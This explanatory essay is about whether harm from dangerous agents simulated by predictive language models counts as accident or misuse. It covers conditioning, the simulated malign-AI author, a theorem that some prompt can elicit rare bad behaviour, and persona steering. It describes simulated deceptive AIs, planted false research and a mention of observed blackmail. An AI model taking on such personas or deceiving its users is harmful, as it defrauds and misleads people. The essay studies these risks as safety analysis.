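# Accident or misuse: classifying harm from dangerous agents that a predictive model simulates faithfully

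## How a model without goals can produce a dangerous agent

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. The training text portrays people with all sorts of aims, including swindlers and poisoners, as well as the murderous computers of science fiction. A network that predicts such text well can also write more of it, even though its training never required it to have goals. It may produce a plan, a threat or a computer command that does serious harm once somebody believes it or carries it out. A user may prompt the model to simulate a dangerous character unintentionally or on purpose. People who work on AI risk commonly sort harm into accidents and misuse, but harm that arises this way is hard to classify as either.

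### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | context). The context is everything the model receives before it produces output, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and results from software tools. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with real documents and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for a single prediction, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability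 of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

A model that has learned in this way to give accurate probabilities is a predictor. To get text out of it, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. A simple chatbot needs little more. The program puts a short preamble in front of the user's first message, announcing a dialogue with a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script turn by turn. (Commercial assistants also go through further training, and how far that changes the picture is an open question.)

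A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a passage completed by a model trained only to predict text. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job that he has secretly wanted for years, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To finish such a passage plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

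Conditioning a predictive model means giving it a context, which narrows the range of likely outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains this by comparing the whole procedure that turned events in the world into training text to a camera. A prompt gives the model the information that this camera has recorded certain words. The model infers which states of the world are most likely to have produced those words, then predicts what the camera would record next. In the paper's example, the prompt is news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, and a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model whose data included his childhood in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead.

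The person who writes the prompt therefore controls its words but not the facts behind them. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just its guess at how such a report would begin.

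### The predictor and what it simulates

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the word "simulator" for a predictor that generates text in this way, and "simulacra" for the people and things that appear in the text. A simulated agent is a goal-directed simulacrum, whether a character or an author. The distinction between simulator and simulacra resembles the one between the laws of physics and the things that obey them. The same laws govern a burglar and the policeman who chases him, but the laws themselves have no goals. Shanahan and colleagues apply the distinction to chatbots. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, but a simulated character can behave as if it had all three.

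This implies what janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restates it as the claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the predictor's own abilities. "Orthogonal" here means independent. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires information about the agent's goal, but the predictor need not share that goal. A chess player can foresee her opponent's next move without wanting him to win. Hubinger and colleagues judge the thesis to be basically right, though they expect many difficulties in steering a predictor towards the agents one wants.

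Bereska and Gavves give the example of a model writing a story about a hero. Heroes in fiction have enemies, so an accurate continuation includes an enemy who harms the hero. Suppose the enemy plans to poison him. The same network writes the plan and, a paragraph later, the hero's escape. If a character's lines proved what the network wanted, it would want the hero both dead and alive. The simpler explanation is that the network writes what each character would probably say at that point in the story.

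A predictor need not settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it with a chatbot playing twenty questions that is supposed to have an object in mind. The chatbot doesn't pick an object at the start and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, many characters fit a conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

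One fair objection to the word "simulate" is that predicting text doesn't always involve an internal replay of whatever produced it. For example, some web pages print a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author probably started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model predicting the page is given the number first and would have to factor it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require such a replay, because it concerns the output. Shanahan and colleagues likewise take no position on whether characters exist as separate representations inside the network.

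### A formula over sources

The idea of many possible characters has an exact form:

P(output | context) = sum over possible sources of P(source | context) × P(output | source, context)

A source is anything that could have produced the text, such as a particular author, a type of person, or a character written by a novelist. The first factor is the probability of that source given the context, and the second is the probability that this source would write the output.

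In an invented example, a predictive model continues an email exchange in which someone who has lost his savings asks a stranger for financial advice. Based on the training data, the stranger is an honest adviser with probability 0.95 and a fraudster with probability 0.05. A fraudster would ask for the bank password in his next message 40% of the time, and an honest adviser never would. The model should therefore produce a request for the password with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Now suppose the context also includes an earlier message in which the stranger guarantees profits. If one fraudster in five writes such a message and only one honest adviser in five hundred does, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a fraudster from 0.05 to about 0.84. The same network, unchanged, should then produce the request with probability of about 0.84 × 0.4 ≈ 0.34.

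Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, derive the same expression with "latent concepts" in place of sources and an integral in place of the sum. They assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that step between unseen states. Under those assumptions, they prove that adding examples to a prompt concentrates the probability on the concept behind the examples, provided that this concept differs enough from the others. Small networks they trained on artificial data learned from examples as predicted. They studied tasks such as matching names to nationalities, so applying the result to characters is an extrapolation. *R²A* (2026) makes that extrapolation in theory, with one factor for selecting a persona and another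 for realising it.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides some evidence about characters. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write in various roles, including a pirate and a dragon, and then measured how improbable each token was for the same model in its ordinary assistant role. The tokens were at first much more improbable than under matching prompts, but became less so as the text went on. This is consistent with the model revising its estimate of who is writing, but also with it merely picking up a style. G. did not trace the internal circuits that could distinguish the two explanations.

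A simulation is faithful if both factors in the formula match what the training data imply. A model makes an error in the first factor if it gives the fraudster too much weight, and in the second if it makes him clumsier than real fraudsters. If both factors are right, the password request is not a prediction error. This is hard to check for a single output, because most contexts never occurred word for word in the training data, so what the data imply about them is an extrapolation.

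### Why better prediction does not remove the danger

A dangerous agent is a simulated agent whose words or actions would cause serious harm if somebody believed them or carried them out. Training does not remove such agents as the model improves, because the loss measures only how far the model's predictions are from the text and has no term for what happens if a reader copies the agent. For example, if the poisoner in a certain kind of thriller goes through with the poisoning in 70% of cases, a model that gives this continuation a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point. A model that gives it 0.1 has an average loss of 1.64, and training will push its prediction towards 0.7.

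A more skilled model also makes the agent it simulates more effective. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A weak predictor would mix up the two lies and expose the deception. The problem can arise even if the model isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues remark that nobody should trust a human or a human-level AI that is doing its best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

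They divide the safety of predictors into two problems. Inner alignment concerns whether training really produced a predictor rather than, for example, a deceptive agent with its own aims that pretends to be one. Outer alignment concerns whether what people have the predictor predict is safe. They acknowledge that this departs from the original usage, which dealt with models that have themselves become optimisers. According to *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, the simulator and its characters each have inner and outer alignment problems, so it matters whose alignment is being discussed.

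Hubinger and colleagues are fairly hopeful about inner alignment, because prediction is a simple objective. They define a pure predictor as one that chooses each output as the best prediction at that point and does not arrange the world to make later predictions easier. They write that it would never try to turn the planet into a supercomputer for making predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do that. The outer problem lies in that exception, since a predictor with perfect inner alignment can still faithfully produce the fraudster or the poisoner whenever the context makes one likely.

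### From text to harm

A predictive model's output causes harm only when a person believes it or software executes it. Bereska and Gavves recall a dialogue model that in 2022 convinced its human operator that it was sentient and asked for help to get out. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot deceives a user into sending real money to a real bank account, and the user would find little consolation in knowing that the chatbot was only playing a role. If the model can send email, post on social media or operate a bank account, it can cause harm without deceiving anyone, because software carries out the character's instructions, such as an order to transfer money. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that merely plays such an agent then starts to look "a little moot".

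The two ways of arriving at a dangerous agent, ordinary contexts and deliberate prompting, are also hard to tell apart from inside the network. An ordinary context is one that nobody wrote to obtain a dangerous agent, while deliberate prompting means writing a context for that purpose. Shanahan and colleagues observe that users can "deliberately or unwittingly" coax a chatbot into a part that its designers never planned. Either route can raise the probability of the same dangerous source, and the network computes identical probabilities for identical contexts, whatever the writer intended.

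Whether harm is classified as an accident or misuse usually depends on intention. An accident is harm that the relevant people did not intend, though who counts as relevant is disputed. Misuse is harm that someone using the system intended. If a purely predictive model faithfully simulates a fraudster and real money is stolen, the model intends nothing, and the fraudster intends the theft only as a character in a novel might. It is then unclear whose intention decides whether the theft was an accident or misuse.

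## How an ordinary context leads to a dangerous agent

A user can get a dangerous agent from a predictor just by asking for very good work. Hubinger and colleagues make this argument in discussing predictors that predict other AI systems. Unusually good work is more likely than ordinary work to come from an AI, and some of the AIs that could have written it are malign, meaning here that they would deliberately harm people. A predictor that weighs the possible authors correctly will therefore sometimes write what a malign AI would write, even though the user only wanted a good answer. The size of this risk depends on how likely it is that an AI wrote the work and that the AI is malign.

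### Why better work points to an AI author

A predictor treats a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists. If the prompt is the title page of a report that solves a famous problem, the predictor has to estimate who could have published that page. Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that the likely source can depend on the date. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

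They expected AI authors to become more probable because AIs would write a larger share of all text and would get better at the kind of work that few humans can do. The share has grown. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. That share rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023 and 8.1 points a year from January 2025. Developers collect training text from the same web, so newer models are trained on more AI-written text than older ones were.

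Hubinger and colleagues had one piece of evidence from a model of their time, a sample from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 that is now only of historical interest. They gave the model the heading "The future of AI" and always took the most probable next token. It wrote a bland essay about unemployment and the misuse of technology, then credited the essay to "an AI writer". They inferred that by the end of the essay the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. When they prompted for the author right after the heading, the model named "Sophia" instead, so the essay may have shifted the estimate. But a credit at the end of an article may be more common when an AI wrote it. OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model, which might have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI, and the same prompt gave different results when they tried it again later.

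### Why the author may be malign

Most AI authors would be harmless, but some could be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt with a publication date one year from now that presents a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Humans are unlikely to find one that soon, which makes an AI author more likely. A deceptive AI might publish a false solution to manipulate the people who rely on it, and nothing in the prompt rules this out.

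*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen et al.) suggests why an imaginary AI would go to this trouble. Suppose an AI has secretly taken over its own world and knows that people in other possible worlds use predictors to read research from worlds like this one. It could plant false research for them to copy, and so gain influence in a world where it doesn't exist. The takeover happens only in the prediction, but the predictor predicts what the AI would plant, and real people read it. The paper calls the danger of reading such output "simulation risk".

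The training data need not contain any text by a malign superintelligence. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor only has to give some probability to such AIs existing and predict that some of them would want to deceive people.

The argument is shorter for a chat assistant. The conversation is already labelled as one between a user and an AI, so the predictor only has to infer what sort of AI is speaking. For that reason, Hubinger and colleagues regarded this use as highly unsafe and proposed that people ask predictors for the work of humans instead.

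### The update in numbers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a text has only two possible sources, a human and a malign AI, and the predictor initially gives the malign AI a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the malign AI would produce whatever text the context calls for, while a human would produce it with probability x. By Bayes' rule:

P(malign AI | context) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999x)

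If the user asks for a routine letter, x is close to 1 and the probability of a malign author stays at about 1 in 10,000. For more ambitious requests it rises quickly:

| Probability that a human would produce the text | Probability of a malign author |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | about 1% |
| 1/10,000 | about 50% |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 99% |

The requested text doesn't have to be sinister. The probability of a malign author rises only because a human author becomes a worse explanation.

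Lucassen and co-authors express the same update in odds. A condition that would come about naturally with probability x multiplies the odds of a malign AI by 1/x. The numerator of 1 reflects the strong assumption that the AI can foresee what people will ask for and arrange its world to match.

A commenter on their post objected that the AI might have to guess what people will request. If it guesses correctly with probability g, and the requested event has natural probability x, the odds are multiplied by only g/x, which could even be less than 1. People could make guessing harder by choosing at random among ten equally useful requests. Someone replied with an example of four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If people pick one at random, the AI guesses it with probability 1/4, and the odds double. But the odds also double if people ask for a world in which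 any one of the four happens, since that has a natural probability of 1/2. At least in this example, choosing at random is no better than making a less specific request. The commenter accepted the point, though the person who replied still wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice.

### A floor under safe requests

In the illustration, the probability of a malign author passes 50% when the chance of a human producing the requested text falls to about the predictor's baseline probability that a malign superintelligence already exists. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor, below which the predictor should be expected to write that superintelligence's output. The risk is still considerable above the floor, since a request ten times as probable as the baseline leaves about a 9% chance of a malign author. If the AI could match only one request in ten, the floor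 would fall to a tenth of the baseline.

The baseline depends on the predictor's own beliefs, so a user may not know how high it is. It might be rather high if the predictor is unsure what rival laboratories have built. Users also can't remove the baseline by describing a world in which nobody could build a powerful AI, for example because a war has destroyed the chip factories. Such a description makes it less likely that an AI will appear later, but an AI that already exists could have faked the news of the war.

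A series of moderate requests can also make a malign author likely. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding a predictor's research back into it to produce more research, because a year's worth of results is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Suppose a human would manage each of three independent steps with probability 1/100, and so all three with probability 1/1,000,000. In the illustration, the probability of a malign author then rises from about 1% after the first step to about 99% after the third. Eventually the predictor may correctly identify a model like itself as the author of the earlier steps. This doesn't help much, because it may not predict that such a model is aligned.

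Asking about the future raises the baseline probability of a malign AI, since powerful AIs are more likely to exist in a few decades than today. If the predictor puts that probability at 1 in 100 for some future date, a request that a human would make with probability 1 in 100 already has about a 50% chance of a malign author. With the baseline of 1 in 10,000 used for the present, the request had to be a hundred times less probable to reach the same 50%. The length of the imagined period also matters, according to Lucassen and co-authors. A request for the results of a thousand years of research allows a thousand years for a misaligned AI to appear, even if the request is otherwise ordinary, while a request for ten years of research might be fine.

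Asking only about the present doesn't solve the problem, because a full solution to alignment is very unlikely to exist today. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless someone finds a way around this, people could safely use a predictor to read future research only if malign AIs were unlikely to exist anyway, which is when they would need the predictor least.

### Many conversations

Even if each conversation has only a small probability of producing a dangerous agent, a widely used model can produce many of them. At an invented probability of 1 in 10 million, a billion conversations would produce about 100 on average, only some of which would cause harm. A billion conversations is a realistic volume, since users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

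The probability is unlikely to be the same in every conversation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the probability of at least one bad output in n independent queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability for one query. They point out that a few queries often account for most of the risk. For example, if 1,000 of the billion conversations each had a 10% chance of producing a dangerous agent and the others had none, the expected number would again be 100. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one of the risky ones.

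Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce the behavior they were testing for, either by sampling many responses or by computing the probability directly. They then used the highest probabilities to forecast the risk in larger sets of queries. In their misuse test, the queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 of these queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The same method might work for ordinary contexts if the test contexts resemble the ones a model will receive in deployment.

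Actual outcomes can also differ widely from the expected number. Hubinger and colleagues imagine that the predictor knows whether malign AIs are likely but users don't. Every run of a similar request would then go the same way. If the whole probability of 1 in 10 million reflected the users' ignorance, a billion runs would still produce 100 dangerous cases on average, but they would almost certainly produce none, and otherwise they would produce a billion. Further runs would therefore not raise the chance of getting at least one dangerous case. Lucassen and co-authors note that a manipulative AI could undermine this reassurance by keeping its traces off the internet. The predictor would then be uncertain too, and separate runs could turn out differently.

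### Other explanations for improbable work

The calculation so far has allowed for only two possible authors, and adding a third can change the result a great deal. Suppose the predictor also gives a probability of 1 in 100 to a benign AI that could meet any request. The probability of a malign author then never rises above about 1%, however unlikely it is that a human could meet the request. The risk then depends on what share of the AIs capable of the work are malign. Hubinger and colleagues accept that predicting an AI would be fine if the AI were likely to be aligned. But they doubt that anyone knows how to align AIs powerful enough for the work they have in mind, and a predictor might also consider such AIs unlikely to be aligned.

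The predictor might also take an improbable text for fiction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a definitive textbook on alignment, with endorsements, could be an April Fools' joke. They had some weak evidence that text-davinci-002 reacted this way. It often labeled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted as authentic a report of snow in New York in July.

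In the illustration, suppose the total probability that the requested text appears as fiction is 1/1,000. If a human would seriously write the text only once in a million cases, the probability of a malign author drops from about 99% to 9%. The user then gets a harmless parody instead of the research. To rule out parody, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence to the prompt, such as news reports and signed statements from researchers. This evidence makes fiction less likely, but an AI that can fake any observation could fake these too, so adding it would raise the probability of a malign author again.

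A predictor could avoid the malign AI in other ways. It might treat the text as a prompt, since its training data contain prompts, and continue with a longer one. Or it might treat the text as a user's question about a world in which alignment research is further along. Hubinger and colleagues mention the second possibility in a footnote. It would put a lower limit on x. For example, if such a world had a probability of 1/1,000 and a human there would write the solution with probability 1/2, x would be at least 1/2,000. With the original baseline of 1 in 10,000, the probability of a malign author would then be at most about 17%.

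### Whom current models take to be the author

The argument assumes that a model can infer a good deal about an author from a text, and current models can. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They asked each model, working without web access or other tools, whether a human or an AI had written a text's prose and whether a human or an AI had supplied its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 got both answers right 27% of the time, and current frontier models 91%. Some models can also identify individual people. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference.

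The chess example suggests that a later date should make an AI author more likely. Desai and colleagues tested something similar by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. The strongest models they tried this on changed at most four verdicts on the prose and four on the ideas, no more than when they answered the same question again. The writing itself apparently gave these models enough evidence without the date. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 of its verdicts on the ideas to "AI" and only one to "human".

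Better work did not always suggest an AI author. The models' explanations cited hedged claims as a sign of AI prose and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of human ideas. But the documents were mostly essays, reviews, news and fiction, which humans can write well. The argument from improbable requests concerns work that humans would hardly ever produce, so the test doesn't show which author a model would predict for such work.

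Quality has a clearer effect when models choose between AI authors. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models pairs of answers and asked each model which answer it had written. The models tended to pick the answer they judged better. They identified their own answers almost perfectly when the other answer came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to choose the author of a text from a list of all ten. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated high quality with those two families. This supports the claim that models infer the author from the quality of the text, but it also shows that the inference can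 be badly wrong. Neither study covered malign authors.

All these tests measured a model's stated verdict about the author, whereas the argument concerns what a predictor infers when it continues a text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that the two can differ considerably. He studied six small open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using German texts by humans and AIs. Simple classifiers could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the human texts from the AI texts. But the models' own answers were often no better than chance, and some models rated the human texts as more AI-like. A model may therefore represent information about an author without using it when asked.

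Laubrock also tested whether the models used base rates as Bayes' rule requires. He told them that AIs had written 20% of the texts, and then that AIs had written 80%. This change should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16. Before assistant training, the models multiplied them by 1.2 to 4 on average. After it, five of the six overreacted, with factors from about 40 to more than 50,000. Part of the difference arose because assistant training made the models' probabilities more extreme in general, and Laubrock cautions that these probabilities may not represent beliefs. Still, models that respond so unevenly to an explicit base rate are unlikely to follow the percentages in the illustration closely.

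In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger still defended a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. The 2023 work had treated some such training as another form of conditioning, so a high reward can act like a prompt for excellent work. A weak predictor is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so a character based on fictional AIs will earn more reward. As the predictor improves, training should increasingly favour characters based on its best guess about real superintelligent AIs, and some of those would be misaligned and good at hiding it. Hubinger thought that most of the misaligned behaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, still came from something close to the fictional kind.

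In the same essay, he lowered his estimate of the probability that scaling up pre-training would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment, from 5–10% to 1–5%. That estimate is about whether a predictor turns into an agent with its own goals, not how often a model that remains a predictor will simulate a malign AI.

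## How deliberate prompting leads to a dangerous agent

Someone who wants a predictor to simulate a dangerous agent can write a prompt that makes such an agent likely to appear, without access to the network's internals. How easily this works depends on how rare the agent is and how much evidence for it fits into the prompt.

### A switch with many positions

The pseudonymous writer porby, in an *FAQ*, calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimiser, meaning one that pursues preferences about the outside world and can't be corrected. Second, nobody can accurately describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. If it is described as a rational agent at all, its only preference is to give the right output for each input. A predictor that continues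 a chess game as a strong player would and a recipe as a cook would might qualify, because it has no aim about chess or food that it keeps in every context.

Porby uses "negligible" to mean much less than 0.1%. The *FAQ* compares this to guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly work out the original.

An imaginary system shows why the second condition isn't enough. A switch makes it act as either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which produces whatever output leads to the worst possible outcomes. The system has no preferences that hold in both positions, so it meets the second condition. But setting the switch at random gives DevilBot half the time, and DevilBot probably won't let anyone switch it back.

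A language model's context works like a switch with a vast number of positions. porby suggests imagining 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, of which only one produces DevilBot, so a random context would almost certainly produce something else. A story about DevilBot wouldn't count, since the output has to be what DevilBot itself would produce. A perfectly good "AngelBot" is about as unlikely to appear by chance, give or take 30 orders of magnitude.

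These odds offer little protection against a person who chooses the position on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ paragraph-length sequences of 107 tokens. Nobody would produce a particular paragraph by drawing tokens at random, but anyone who knows what it should contain can type it in a minute or two.

porby accepts this, and writes that if a strong predictor is conditioned to predict only "doombringing sequences", doom will follow. The claimed advantage of a goal-agnostic system is about what happens by default. A powerful optimiser with a badly chosen goal is dangerous as soon as somebody starts it, while a broad predictor becomes dangerous only if its training data or its context singles out a dangerous agent.

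The first condition also guarantees less than it might seem to, because users don't write at random. Even an innocent request is highly selective, so a request for excellent research could point to a malign author. porby acknowledges that the definition doesn't require dangerous agents to be hard to specify. A system could satisfy it and still be extremely dangerous to use, though porby sees no reason to build one like that. DevilBot is also an extreme case. Swindlers and bullies are common in human writing, so a predictor should give them a much higher probability than one in 10⁵⁰⁰, and a user can get one with a much shorter prompt.

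A commenter replying to porby feared that this route to safe AI would fail because people would be tempted to give such a system goals, if doing so were easy and brought them great power. The *FAQ* partly answers this concern. A person who turns a predictor into a single-minded optimiser will often get something useless, because the optimiser exploits whatever the person forgot to specify. Companies can see this happen in harmless cases and have a commercial reason to avoid it. The answer is less reassuring about people who want to do harm, since they may not mind the side effects, and porby says that goal agnosticism by itself doesn't stop misuse.

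### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out a behaviour however rare it is without one. They start with a function that scores every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score on a prompt is the average score of the sentences it might write next. They then split the model's distribution P into two parts:

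P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. This is the earlier formula for the case of two sources.

The theorem requires α to be greater than zero. It also assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ, and that the components stay distinguishable. In text generated by P₋, each new sentence must on average be evidence that it came from P₋ rather than P₊. This evidence is measured by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊, and its average must stay above some positive number β however long the text becomes.

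Given these assumptions, for any margin ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The theorem guarantees one with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

A rarer behaviour needs a longer prompt, but only logarithmically, and a more distinguishable behaviour needs a shorter one. The following invented values use ε = 0.1 and round up to whole sentences:

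| Share of the bad component (α) | Evidence per sentence (β) | Guaranteed prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 7 sentences |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 12 sentences |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 26 sentences |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ | 2 | 578 sentences |

A safety measure that made the behaviour 10,000 times rarer, without changing β, would therefore lengthen the guaranteed prompt from 7 sentences to 12. If DevilBot met the assumptions, a prompt the length of a long short story could reach even the single DevilBot position.

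Wolf and colleagues also considered some common defences. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the expression in brackets grows by ln n. With 100 answers and β = 2, this adds a little over two sentences to the required prompt. Under additional assumptions, a fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Bad behaviour can also be harder to prompt in a conversation, because each well-behaved reply adds evidence for P₊ to the context.

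This result guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but doesn't specify what it contains. The proof relies on text drawn from P₋, a component that nobody can separate from the rest of a real model. Wolf and colleagues therefore used separately trained models as stand-ins to estimate β and ln(1/α) for Meta's LLaMA models. Their estimates were 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for ln(1/α), which corresponds to a share α for that component of between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. With these values, a prompt of a few sentences would be enough. But the behaviours they measured were mild, such as a lack of agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and the figures might be quite different for a dangerous agent.

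One of their measurements suggests that training a model to behave well can have mixed effects. β was about five times larger in a chat model than in the same model before assistant training. This would make sense if such training selects one assistant character from the many a model can simulate, as Marks and colleagues propose. The other characters would become rarer, but also easier to tell apart from the assistant. In the formula, the first change lengthens the guaranteed prompt and the second shortens it. If α is 1 in 10,000 and β rises from 1 to 5, the behaviour would have to become more than 10²² times rarer to keep the guaranteed prompt at its original length of 13 sentences. Wolf and colleagues only conjecture that assistant training has this effect in general.

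The requirement that α be above zero is easy to meet, since standard language models never give any token a probability of exactly zero. The other two assumptions are harder to meet. A simulated villain may relent if the story gives him a reason to, which would violate the assumption that P₋ stays bad after every prompt. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence, and one cruel sentence doesn't show that an agent can carry out a fraud over several weeks. Wolf and colleagues think they could extend the proof to longer passages, with different values of α and β. The theorem covers only the model's own distribution, so it doesn't rule out protection by separate software that blocks a prompt or an answer.

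### What a prompt contributes, in bits

Evidence for a particular source can be counted in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. The following numbers are again an illustration and don't describe any real model. To move a source from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to even odds, a prompt has to supply log₂(10,000) bits, or about 13.3. The probability doesn't rise evenly along the way:

| Evidence for the source | Probability of the source |
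|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.01% |
| 7 bits | 1.3% |
| 10 bits | 9% |
| 13.3 bits | 50% |
| 16 bits | 87% |
| 20 bits | 99% |

After more than half of the 13.3 bits, the source is still very unlikely. A tester who stopped there might conclude that the model was safe, even though about six more bits would make the source as likely as not.

Real models can follow a curve of roughly this shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contexts with increasing amounts of evidence for one of five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They measured the probability that the model would answer a yes-or-no question as that persona would. This probability changed slowly at first, then quickly around the halfway point. They fitted an equation in which the log odds of a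 persona are its starting log odds plus the evidence from the context, with another term for direct changes to the model's internal activity. Its predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that each further piece of similar evidence counted for less than the one before, which suggests a correction to simple addition. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, for instance, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples. Wolf and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the average evidence per sentence never falls below β, so their formula may underestimate how long a prompt must be when evidence weakens in this way. They also give a version for evidence that fades gradually. Bigelow and colleagues studied small models and averaged over many questions, and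 answering a questionnaire like a psychopath is much easier than acting like one.

The number of bits a prompt supplies doesn't depend on why someone wrote it. In the previous section's illustration, a user who only wanted excellent work supplied 13.3 bits with a request that a human would fulfil once in 10,000 cases. A user who deliberately described a malign AI might supply just as many.

The invented financial adviser's promise of guaranteed profits was 100 times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest adviser, which amounts to about 6.6 bits of evidence for fraud. Two independent messages of that kind would supply 13.3 bits. A criminal who wanted a script could write both messages and ask what the adviser would say next. A worried customer who had received the same two messages could paste them in and ask the same question, hoping to recognise the trick when it came. Their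 prompts could match word for word, so the arithmetic alone can't show whether anyone meant to obtain a dangerous agent.

A document can contain plenty of crime and still give little evidence about who speaks next. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a context led susceptible models into broad misbehaviour when the context presented them as behaviour to continue. Presenting them as evidence to consult did not have the same effect. If the customer asked for an assessment of the messages, the messages would probably be much weaker evidence that the next speaker is a fraudster.

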